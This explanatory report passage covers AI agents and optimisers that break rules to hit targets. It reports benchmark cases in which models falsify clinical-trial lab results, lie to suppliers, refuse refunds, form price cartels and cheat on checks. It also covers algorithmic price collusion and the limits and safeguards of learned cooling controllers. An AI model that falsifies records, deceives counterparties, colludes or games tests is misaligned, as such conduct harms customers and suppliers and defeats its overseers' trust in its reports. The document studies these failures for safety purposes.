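A language-model agent can have the same incentive as the paper mill if it can edit the records that determine its score. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 simulated jobs in which honest work would typically miss a business target. Each agent received a role, a set of ethical or safety rules, a task and a computer with working files. One scenario required an agent to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25, calling them data-entry errors.

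Each scenario has two versions, one with instructions that require the result and one with instructions that only describe it as desirable. A May 2026 update of the study ran 12 models once on each version. Four language models scored the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, but a model's score for its own run did not count. A run counted as a violation if the median score was at least 3, the score for intentional misconduct.

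Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Making the result mandatory had less effect than one might expect. The model broke the rules in both versions in 109 pairs of runs, only in the mandatory version in 50, and only in the optional version in 30.

Rates of rule-breaking differed widely across the logistics scenarios. Agents broke the rules in 5 of 24 runs when optimising drone deliveries, and in 7 of 24 when managing a transport fleet, where safety competed with efficiency. They broke them in 14 of 24 runs of a purchasing scenario, where the agent was supposed to cut costs and get an order through a budget audit. In the milder version of that task, the agent was explicitly told that passing the audit was not mandatory.

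The purchasing figure is less certain than the others. Only six verdicts in the whole study would have changed if models had been allowed to help judge their own runs, and three were in this scenario. In two of those three, two judges gave a 0 and two gave a 3. If all three verdicts were reversed, the rate would fall from 58% to 46%. The choice of scenario affects the rate even more. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal. These percentages are therefore useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but they don't predict how often a purchasing agent would break rules at work.

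In 247 of 298 cases, models recognised the misconduct when they judged their own runs afterwards. This doesn't establish that they had recognised it while acting, because the judging instructions told them to give a high score for putting targets ahead of rules. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly reported that models exploited errors in the scoring code on programming and research tasks, but when asked, they rejected cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it. Explaining the intended goal more clearly would not be enough to prevent this behaviour in a model that already understands the goal.

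Newer models did not reliably commit fewer violations. The violation rate rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% with Grok 4.1 to 62.8% with Grok 4.20. Five of the nine model families improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance. A company that replaces the model behind a purchasing agent should therefore test the agent's conduct again, even if the new model is better at the job.

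### A year of running a vending machine

Long simulations give an agent many more chances to mistreat the people it deals with. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether a model could run a simulated vending machine for a long time without losing track of the business, and performance often deteriorated. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine, which costs $2 a day to keep in place. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch to worse terms, deliveries arrive late and customers ask for refunds. The agent is told that it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

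That objective doesn't count a supplier's losses or a customer's unpaid refund. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported six runs per model and compared the new models with earlier ones.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
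| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, concealed duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about thirty times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or if its reasoning showed that it had made up the number. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused, and the new supplier matched it. The lie cut the price by 26%, which raises the bank balance as much as an honestly negotiated discount of the same size.

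However, a high score did not require dishonesty, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. An honest agent could therefore gain far more by planning better than by inventing quotes.

In the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described how Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices, pushing bottled water up to $3, and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. In a later game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7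 did not collude in their four games together. These newer models faced different opponents than the earlier ones had, but Opus 5.5's repeated refusals to collude suggest that at least its behaviour had changed.

Early trials in real shops showed the opposite weakness. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let staff talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and the shop lost money. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish before the business failed.

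The losses in these shops came from agents that were too eager to please their customers, but the newer models in the simulations were better at making money and more often made it at someone else's expense. Simulated suppliers can't sue or refuse to deal with the agent next year, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, so the rate of lying in real trade could be higher or lower. Andon Labs also looks for deception and the scamming of customers in its real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covered seven of them, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, which is a small sample for detecting rare misconduct.

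### How much the rates vary between tests

The newest rates are lower for the best models, but the gap between models remains very large. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios that test whether an agent will satisfy a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gemini's figure matches Grok 4.20's in the test of business targets only by coincidence.

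Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that models often learn to cheat in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model did the work. It recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a normal day. If an agent had 50 independent opportunities a day and cheated at 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about a third of days. Real work probably offers fewer tempting opportunities than a test does, but a purchasing department may run hundreds of agents.

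Other tests give different numbers for the same model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that on CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, with Grok at 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But good conduct in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as GPT-6 Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

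Suppliers of ordering software could not reasonably quote any of these rates as a measure of the model's honesty. The useful test for a company is to run the model on its own purchasing task, with its own targets, enough times to detect a failure rate it would care about.

### High prices without an agreement

The vending agents formed cartels by email. Pricing software can also reach high prices without any communication. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms whose software knew nothing about the market and learned only from its own profits. Each program used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action $a$ is in each situation $s$. After every round, it updates the relevant entry:

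$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ the new situation, $\alpha$ the speed of learning and $\delta$ the weight on future profits. The action was a price, and the situation was the set of prices from the previous round.

To measure the result, the study compared average profit $\bar\pi$ with the profit $\pi^N$ that firms would make by competing and the profit $\pi^M$ they would make by acting as one monopoly:

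$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

$\Delta$ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. With two firms, it was typically about 0.85. If one firm cut its price, the other responded with its own cuts, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from doing it, although nobody had programmed the punishment.

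A serious objection is that the programs learn slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take 97 years with one price change an hour and eight years even with one every five minutes. A company could train its software in a simulator first, but the simulated rival might not behave like the real one.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2025), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds and quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt's wording was changed slightly to remind the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more. In their written plans, agents whose prompt lacked this reminder expressed more concern about starting a price war.

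These markets are also simpler than real ones. Demand hardly changes, the firms are alike, and no new firm enters to undercut them. High prices are harder to sustain with more firms. In the Q-learning study, $\Delta$ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, which is still far from the competitive level. New rivals probably restrain prices more when they can enter quickly. A competitor can install another vending machine on the same street within weeks, but a new power station takes years to build.

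Evidence from real fuel prices makes it harder to dismiss the simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. Margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had simply forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing patterns, and they couldn't see how the programs worked.

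Electricity markets make such strategies easier because the same companies bid against each other every day, demand is hard to postpone, and prices are public. Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007), in *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, simulated two learning generators on a small network and found that the generators could learn to hold back capacity and keep prices high. This is the same strategy as closing one of the three power stations, but the software found it by trial and error.

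Batteries can do something similar. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated a few batteries whose software learned separately when to buy and sell. The batteries reached outcomes that looked like collusion without communicating. Abada and Lambin attribute this to the programs settling on a profitable pattern before they had tried enough alternatives. If that is the main cause, more capable software might compete harder, and high prices would not show that the programs had learned to punish each other. A regulator could also intervene while the programs are learning. The explanation matters mainly for choosing the remedy, because customers pay the same high price either way.

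### Rules outside the objective

Better objectives help, and in some cases they are enough to solve the problem. A battery owner can add the cost of wear to the objective, and a retailer can add the cost of spoiled food. A grid operator can replace a baseline that customers can influence with one they can't.

A penalty for breaking a rule is much less dependable, because the optimiser weighs it against the gain. If a site can make €500 by inflating its baseline and has a 1% chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than €50,000 will deter a purely profit-seeking program. Rumford paid a penalty of about 3.5 times the money it returned. Repayment plus a penalty on that scale would deter such a program only if the chance of being caught was above 22%. Regulators can raise fines, but they often don't know how likely they are to detect a violation.

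Li and colleagues therefore recommend training agents to treat ethical, legal and safety requirements as limits on which plans they may consider, so that no result, however good, can outweigh a violation. GPT-6 Astra's conduct suggests that training can achieve much of this, since it ran the vending machine under the same profit-only instruction as the models that lied. But most models in the test of business targets broke rules in their instructions in at least a quarter of runs, so writing a rule such as "never falsify records" in a prompt doesn't reliably enforce it.

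Restricting what the agent can do is a stronger safeguard against some kinds of misconduct. The trial-recruitment agent could change the patients' results because it had permission to write to the files. With read-only access, it couldn't have falsified the originals, whatever its objective rewarded, although it could still have written a false report. Similarly, a purchasing agent should not be able to edit the delivery records or audit results that determine its score. A separate program could also check any price the agent quotes to a supplier against the company's invoices before the email goes out, which would have stopped the $1.00 soda claim.

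No such check determines what price a company may charge. Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits agreements to fix prices, but it generally allows rivals to arrive at high prices independently, as the Q-learning programs did. The company that owns the software profits from those prices, so it has little reason to forbid them. In electricity markets, regulators already watch for generators that hold back capacity, and many markets cap bids. Regulators can enforce a cap without proving that two programs colluded, but a cap set too low can stop a generator from recovering its costs during a real shortage.

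## How an optimiser crosses a safety limit, and what live cooling plants show

A regulator can check an electricity bid against a price cap before accepting it. Temperature limits, like voltage limits on a grid, are harder to enforce in advance because the controller sets a fan speed or valve position and can only predict the resulting temperature. An optimiser can therefore break even a correctly specified limit, and the risk is greatest where running close to the limit saves money.

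Cooling is the best-documented case, because several companies have let learned controllers run live plants and published results. In a typical data centre, chillers and cooling towers make cold water, and air units use it to cool the air they blow towards the servers. Cooling takes about 30% to 40% of the energy in a large data centre (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

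### Why the cheapest operating point is often on a limit

Suppose the air in front of the servers must stay at or below 25°C, and each extra degree saves €100 a day because the chillers have less to do. If $C(T)$ is the daily cost at temperature $T$, the optimiser solves

$$\min_T\; C(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \le 25$$

The cost falls with every degree the air is allowed to warm, so the cheapest allowed setting is exactly the 25°C limit. The best setting is at the limit in any problem where the cost is still falling when the setting reaches it. An operator who keeps the air at 23.5°C instead pays €150 a day for a safety margin, the gap deliberately kept between the operating point and a limit. Electricity bills include the €150 but don't show the overheating it prevents. An optimiser scored on energy use will remove the margin unless someone builds it into the constraint.

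Engineers sometimes deliberately design a controller to run a system close to its limits. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for a Google server floor that was meant to keep temperature and air pressure close to, but not above, their upper limits while using as little power and water as possible.

Other settings use the least electricity well inside their limits. Cooling towers use more electricity to produce colder water, but the colder water saves electricity in the chillers, so total use is lowest at an intermediate water temperature. A controller that finds this temperature saves energy without reducing the safety margin. A company's reported saving may therefore come from better coordination or just from running the plant warmer, which does reduce the margin.

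### How quickly a margin stops working

Readings scatter around their target even in a well-run plant. If their standard deviation is 0.5°C, a limit 1.5°C from the target is three standard deviations away, and a normally distributed reading crosses it with a probability of 0.00135. A controller that checks every five minutes takes 288 readings a day. If the readings are independent, the expected number of breaches is 288 × 0.00135, or about 0.4 a day.

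If the engineers underestimated the spread and it is really 0.75°C, the same 1.5°C is only two standard deviations. The expected number of breaches then rises to about 6.6 a day, which is 17 times as many for a spread 1.5 times as large.

| Margin, in estimated standard deviations | Breaches a day if the estimate is right | Breaches a day if the true spread is 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 26 |
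| 3 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.009 (one in 110 days) | 1.1 |

A room that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes, so real readings are not independent. This doesn't change the average number of readings above the limit, but it bunches them together, so the plant has fewer but longer breaches.

The spread is easy to underestimate when a new optimiser takes over, because the available records mostly cover the range where the old controller kept the plant. The optimiser then moves the plant to cheaper operating conditions that the records hardly cover, where its predictions are likely to be less accurate.

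### Why the best-looking action is often the most flattering error

The table assumes that prediction errors are unrelated to the choice of action. An optimiser breaks that assumption because it picks the action with the best prediction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an action chosen this way turns out worse than predicted on average, even if the estimates are unbiased.

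When options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 4.4 with 100,000. If predictions of a plant's energy use have errors with a standard deviation of 2%, the best-looking of 100,000 equally good actions would appear to save almost 9% but would save nothing.

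The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Call the chosen option $c$ and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b$$

because the chosen option has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and at most as high a true value. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

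The figure of 4.4 is close to a worst case, because real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

Correlated errors also reduce the bias. A wrong weather forecast affects the predictions for all the actions and hardly changes their ranking. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 4.4 to 1.4. A neural network usually makes similar errors for similar actions, so 100,000 candidates provide far fewer than 100,000 independent chances to be wrong.

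Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and adjust it towards what one would have expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that this requires probability distributions, and it is not clear where they should come from.

Selection can also favour actions whose predicted temperatures are too low, and this can cause a breach. Suppose 1,000 candidate actions each cost less than any safe one, and each would take the air to 1°C above the limit. Temperature predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the controller accepts only actions predicted to stay at least 0.5°C below the limit. An unsafe action gets through only if its prediction is at least 1.5°C too low, which happens about once in 740 tries. With 1,000 such actions, at least one gets through about 74% of the time. The optimiser then chooses an unsafe action because it costs less than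 any safe one. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all 1,000 actions would pass or fail together, and the chance of a breach would fall to about one in 740.

A safety margin that is large enough for checking one proposed action can therefore be too small when an optimiser searches through many. Giving the optimiser more computing power may make the same margin less protective, because the optimiser can then compare more actions.

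### A controller that compares 100,000 actions

The AI company DeepMind, its sister company Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested such a search on two live chiller plants. One served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller and its problems in unusual detail.

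Every five minutes, the controller chooses 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its designers gave it 59 limits on the settings, for example a maximum temperature setpoint for one chiller. The controller can check these exactly before it acts, so they are hard constraints. Another 24 limits apply to future sensor readings that it can only predict, such as the water temperature in the main supply pipe.

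The controller first generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use and the most extreme value that each limited reading will reach in the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $u$ an upper limit, the controller keeps the combination only if

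$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1. It then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding one standard deviation to that prediction too. In 5% of steps it does the reverse and favours combinations whose energy use is uncertain but might be low, so that it collects new data. Even these must first pass the check on predicted readings.

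Adding $\sigma$ counteracts the selection of errors, because the networks' predictions tend to differ more for actions that are poorly covered by their training data. But $\sigma$ measures the spread of the predictions, which can be much smaller than their error. All ten networks learn from the same records and differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data, so a fault in the records can bias all their predictions. One standard deviation is also a thin margin. Even if $\sigma$ were exactly the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, an action that only just passed the test would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit.

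Luo and colleagues knew they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits. The building managers tolerated small violations, but the team found it very hard to get them to assign a penalty to each one, as a soft constraint would require.

Each live test lasted three months, and the new controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and demand, the new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so this was a fairly demanding comparison. Part of the saving came from adjusting the balance between towers and chillers, for which Trane's rules used a fixed setting. The new controller saved most in cool weather at low load and least when the equipment was close to full capacity, as expected if it mainly improved coordination.

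### Conflicting limits and missing limits

The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but nobody had ever asked them for a complete list of limits. Luo and colleagues drew one up with them and with Trane. Some of the limits contradicted each other, and in some control steps they left no feasible action. The controller then handed the plant back to Trane's rule-based controller while the team worked out which limits to change. The team also relaxed limits that forbade actions Trane's controller took routinely.

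These mistakes were noticeable because they stopped the new controller or made it too cautious. A missing limit is not noticeable in this way, because the optimiser keeps running and reporting good savings. It will go past where the limit should have been whenever that is cheaper. Human operators often respect unwritten limits, such as not running a noisy old pump at full speed, so the plant's history may contain no sign that the limit was needed.

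A listed limit can also have no effect. The team found sensors that reported in different units from their limits. An upper limit of 45, meant in degrees Fahrenheit, would never stop a controller whose sensor reported chilled water temperature in Celsius.

Some limits also require predictions further ahead than the controller could make. To protect the chillers, the team let them switch on or off at most once every two hours. A chiller should therefore be turned off only if the others can provide enough cooling for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team used a set of rules to make this decision instead of the networks.

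### Predictions that ignored the action

The check on future readings is useless if the predictions don't depend on what the controller does. Luo and colleagues found this fault in early versions of their models. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could reproduce its records well from the weather and cooling demand alone, and they learned to predict without using the settings. Such a model predicts the same water temperature for all 100,000 combinations, so the check accepts or rejects them all together. The ten networks may also agree closely, which makes the margin small when it should be large.

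The model's average error on recorded data, the usual test, did not reveal the problem. The team therefore wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, when little cooling is needed, running two chillers should use more energy than running one, so a model that predicted no difference failed. The team also cut the number of sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and trained the model only on data from the new controller, although Trane's records were about ten times as large. Some of these changes increased the average error, but the team accepted this to get predictions that responded to the settings.

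Lazic and colleagues met the same difficulty on the Google server floor. They trained one model on a week of records from the existing PID controllers and another on three hours of data collected while they varied fan and valve settings at random. The first model had 56 times as much data, but the controller using it kept temperatures and pressures further from their targets and cost about 7% more to run under comparable conditions. Good predictions near a limit therefore require experiments on the live plant. Lazic and colleagues kept theirs within ranges that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how far each setting could move at once.

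### Limits that rest on a faulty sensor

At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, the main supply pipe had an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C). A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in that pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the pipe sensor read 43°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

Luo and colleagues list this among the controller's improvements, which is correct if the sensor in the pipe is accurate. If the chiller's sensor is the accurate one, the water really is at 47°F and no record shows a breach. Sensor errors don't cancel out under an optimiser as they might under a fixed rule. When a sensor reads too cold, the controller can save energy by running the water warmer, and it will do so by the full amount of the error.

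The team also saw sensor readings drift slowly and then jump when someone recalibrated the sensors. After a jump, the controller's learned correction would be wrong until the controller had gathered enough new data. Recalibration, a routine safety measure, can therefore briefly make a learned controller less safe.

Both the new controller and Trane's broke some limits on future readings. In one live test, both met the limits most of the time and at similar rates. Some limits were tighter than they needed to be, so some breaches posed no risk. If a breach exceeded a tolerated amount, the plant automatically returned to Trane's rules, and an operator had to switch the new controller back on. Luo and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

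### Google's data centres and the eight safeguards

This controller descended from one that Google built for its own data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced software that recommended cooling settings for operators to check and enter. The operators liked the advice but found that carrying it out took too much work. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that software running in the cloud was now controlling the cooling of several data centres directly, under the operators' supervision. They listed eight safeguards:

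1. The software estimates its uncertainty and discards actions in which it has low confidence.
2. It checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for breaches of the safety limits.
5. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
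6. The handover is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the plant.
7. Conventional rules are ready to take over if the AI has to stop.
8. Operators can override the AI at any time.

The two checks in the second safeguard work well against a corrupted command or a setting outside its permitted range. They are less useful against a wrong prediction, because a permitted setting can still lead to an unsafe temperature. Monitoring and the automatic switch catch that case, but only after the plant has crossed the limit, so the limit must leave a margin before damage occurs.

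Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Compared with the plants' historical performance, savings rose from about 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. That is a weaker comparison than Luo and colleagues' alternating days, so the 30% does not show that this controller was better than theirs. One operator was impressed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which saved energy without moving towards the upper temperature limit. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable but do not report how many breaches or handovers occurred.

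Researchers disagree about whether Google's system was reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term and describe neural networks that predict the results of possible actions. Luo and colleagues, several of them from the same two companies, call their method reinforcement learning and say its core is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the two Trane sites but not Google's data centres, because he requires a public primary source that establishes more than predictive control. Even people inside Google used the terms loosely, since Lazic and colleagues called their predictive controller reinforcement learning. Rawat's caution is reasonable for a count of applications, but the label makes little difference to safety. The Google and Trane systems both search a large set of actions for the best predicted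 result, so both can choose an action because the model overestimates how well it will work.

### Two thousand hours in a Chinese data centre

Zhan and colleagues, mostly from Tsinghua University, ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing site. The controller set the air units' fan speeds and water valves. It improved the units' energy efficiency by 14% to 21% compared with the existing PID controllers, without breaching the 25°C limit or any other safety or operating limit.

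The data centre's owner first let the new controller run four of the ten or eleven air units in each room, then six and finally all of them. While the new controller ran only four units, PID controllers ran the rest and could presumably make up for many of the new one's mistakes. In the main comparison, the runs in which it controlled every unit lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 in the other, so most of the 2,000 hours are evidence about partial control.

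No breaches in 2,000 hours is a good result, but it doesn't establish that breaches are very rare. If they happened independently at a steady rate of 13 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

The controller had also learned to stay away from the limit. For each temperature reading $T$ and limit $\rho$, its training reward included a penalty proportional to

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,T-\rho}\bigr)$$

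This is a soft constraint, but it starts to lower the score before the reading reaches the limit. The expression is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above. In a two-day comparison, the air in front of the servers was slightly cooler under the new controller than under PID control, and it stayed well below 25°C throughout. The new controller saved energy by running the fans more slowly, opening the water valves slightly further and coordinating the units. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a plant can save energy without reducing its safety margin, but it provides little evidence of how the controller would behave close to the limit.

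Opening the valves further could shift some electricity use from the air units to the chillers, which the 14% to 21% figure leaves out. Zhan and colleagues checked for this with one before-and-after comparison per room and found no noticeable change in the speed of the water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. They did not report the chillers' electricity use. The air units used only about 25 kW in one room and 37 kW in the other, compared with 550 to 610 kW for the servers, so even a small extra load on the chillers could matter.

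Because the owner would not tolerate risky experiments in a working data centre, Zhan and colleagues compared their controller with others on a test rig with 22 real servers and one air unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22°C to make the task harder and ran each controller for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy but repeatedly broke the limit. One of them used conservative Q-learning, a method designed to lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the recorded data. Zhan and colleagues' controller saved the most energy and did not break the limit.

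Learning from records is risky partly because the Q-learning update described in the previous section selects the highest estimated value among the possible next actions. If the records contain few examples of an action, its estimate can be far too high, and the update then passes that error on to other estimates. Zhan and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising actions that differed from those in the records and by building some of the physics of heat flow into the model.

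*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for liquid-cooled data centres, includes a staged plan for moving a learned controller to a real plant. Before live use, the controller runs in "shadow mode", reading real sensors but only logging its decisions, so that operators can compare them with the existing system's. This can safely catch bad data and absurd commands, but it can't reveal growing swings or a model that wrongly predicts the effects of its own actions, because the plant never responds to those actions. The final stage, in which the controller gradually takes over, has to test for both problems.

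### Newer deployments and the use of the extra margin

Meta has used reinforcement learning since 2021 to set the airflow in one of its data-centre regions. Meta (2024) reported that this cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, averaged over a range of weather, and that temperatures never left their specified range. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a 20% saving requires only about 7% less airflow if the flow is steady. Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator, partly so that the training could include conditions missing from the records. Meta was then extending the method to its other existing data centres.

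Liquid-cooled AI data centres are a harder test, because thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for cooling, announced in March that its reinforcement-learning agent was running on live clusters, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave. An ordinary PID controller responds only once the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent measures the electricity going into the racks, which rises before the coolant temperature does, and changes the setpoint in under ten seconds. In side-by-side tests with a well-tuned PID controller, the agent reduced temperature overshoots during sudden load increases by 75% to 80%. CoreWeave was extending the agent to the rest of its liquid-cooled fleet.

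Smaller overshoots make the plant safer if nothing else changes. But Phaidra's main selling point is that operators can then raise the water temperature and use the saved electricity for computing. The company estimates that this could bring in billions of dollars a year at a one-gigawatt site.

Suppose better control reduces the standard deviation of a plant's temperature readings from 0.5°C to 0.2°C. An operator who keeps a margin of three standard deviations can then cut it from 1.5°C to 0.6°C without causing more breaches. But if a pump fails and the temperature rises by 0.2°C a minute, the operator now has three minutes before the plant reaches its limit, instead of the seven and a half that the old margin would have given. The old margin also protected against pump failures, though perhaps nobody had set it for that purpose. An operator can avoid losing this protection by calculating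 two minimum margins, one from the variation in the readings and one from the time needed to respond to a fault, and using the larger.

Researchers have also moved towards enforcing limits more strictly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a September review, reports that correcting a learned controller's actions before they reach the plant reduced temperature violations far more than adding penalties to its reward did.

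### Which failures have happened

Most of the documented failures in live cooling plants occurred at Luo and colleagues' two sites: contradictory limits, models whose predictions did not reflect the controller's actions, drifting sensors and breaches of predicted limits. On Zhan and colleagues' test rig, which used real servers outside production, learned controllers also saved energy by exceeding the temperature limit.

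None of these publications describes a learned controller damaging a working cooling plant or setting off growing swings. Nor do they trace any breach in a live plant to the optimiser's selection of prediction errors, or to a limit the optimiser had not been given. The mathematics of selection is not in doubt, but the size of the effect in a real plant is unknown because it depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

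The lack of reported accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. As with the chemical plants, most of the results come from the controllers' own builders, who seldom report how often a fallback controller had to take over. Cooling also tolerates control errors relatively well. Water and air take minutes to warm up, chips slow down when they get too hot, and operators can usually return the plant to its previous control rules.

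Operators could measure the effect of selection from data they already have. A controller of this kind stores a predicted temperature for every action it chooses, and sensors record the actual temperature that follows. If the model's predictions are right on average across the recorded data but too low for the chosen actions, the optimiser is favouring actions whose temperatures the model underestimates. The safety margin then needs to grow by the average gap between the predicted and actual temperatures for those actions.

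## Accidents in automated power and gas systems

Electricity grids can fail in seconds, whereas cooling plants usually give operators a few minutes to notice a mistake. Automatic equipment has contributed to some of the worst grid accidents. Official investigators have reconstructed four cases in detail: a turbine that broke loose in Siberia, winter blackouts in Texas, a sudden loss of demand in Virginia, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal. As far as they established, none involved a learned controller. The automatic equipment followed fixed rules, and in Texas people ordered the largest power cuts. But the limits and feedback loops were physical, so an AI optimiser controlling the same equipment would face them too.

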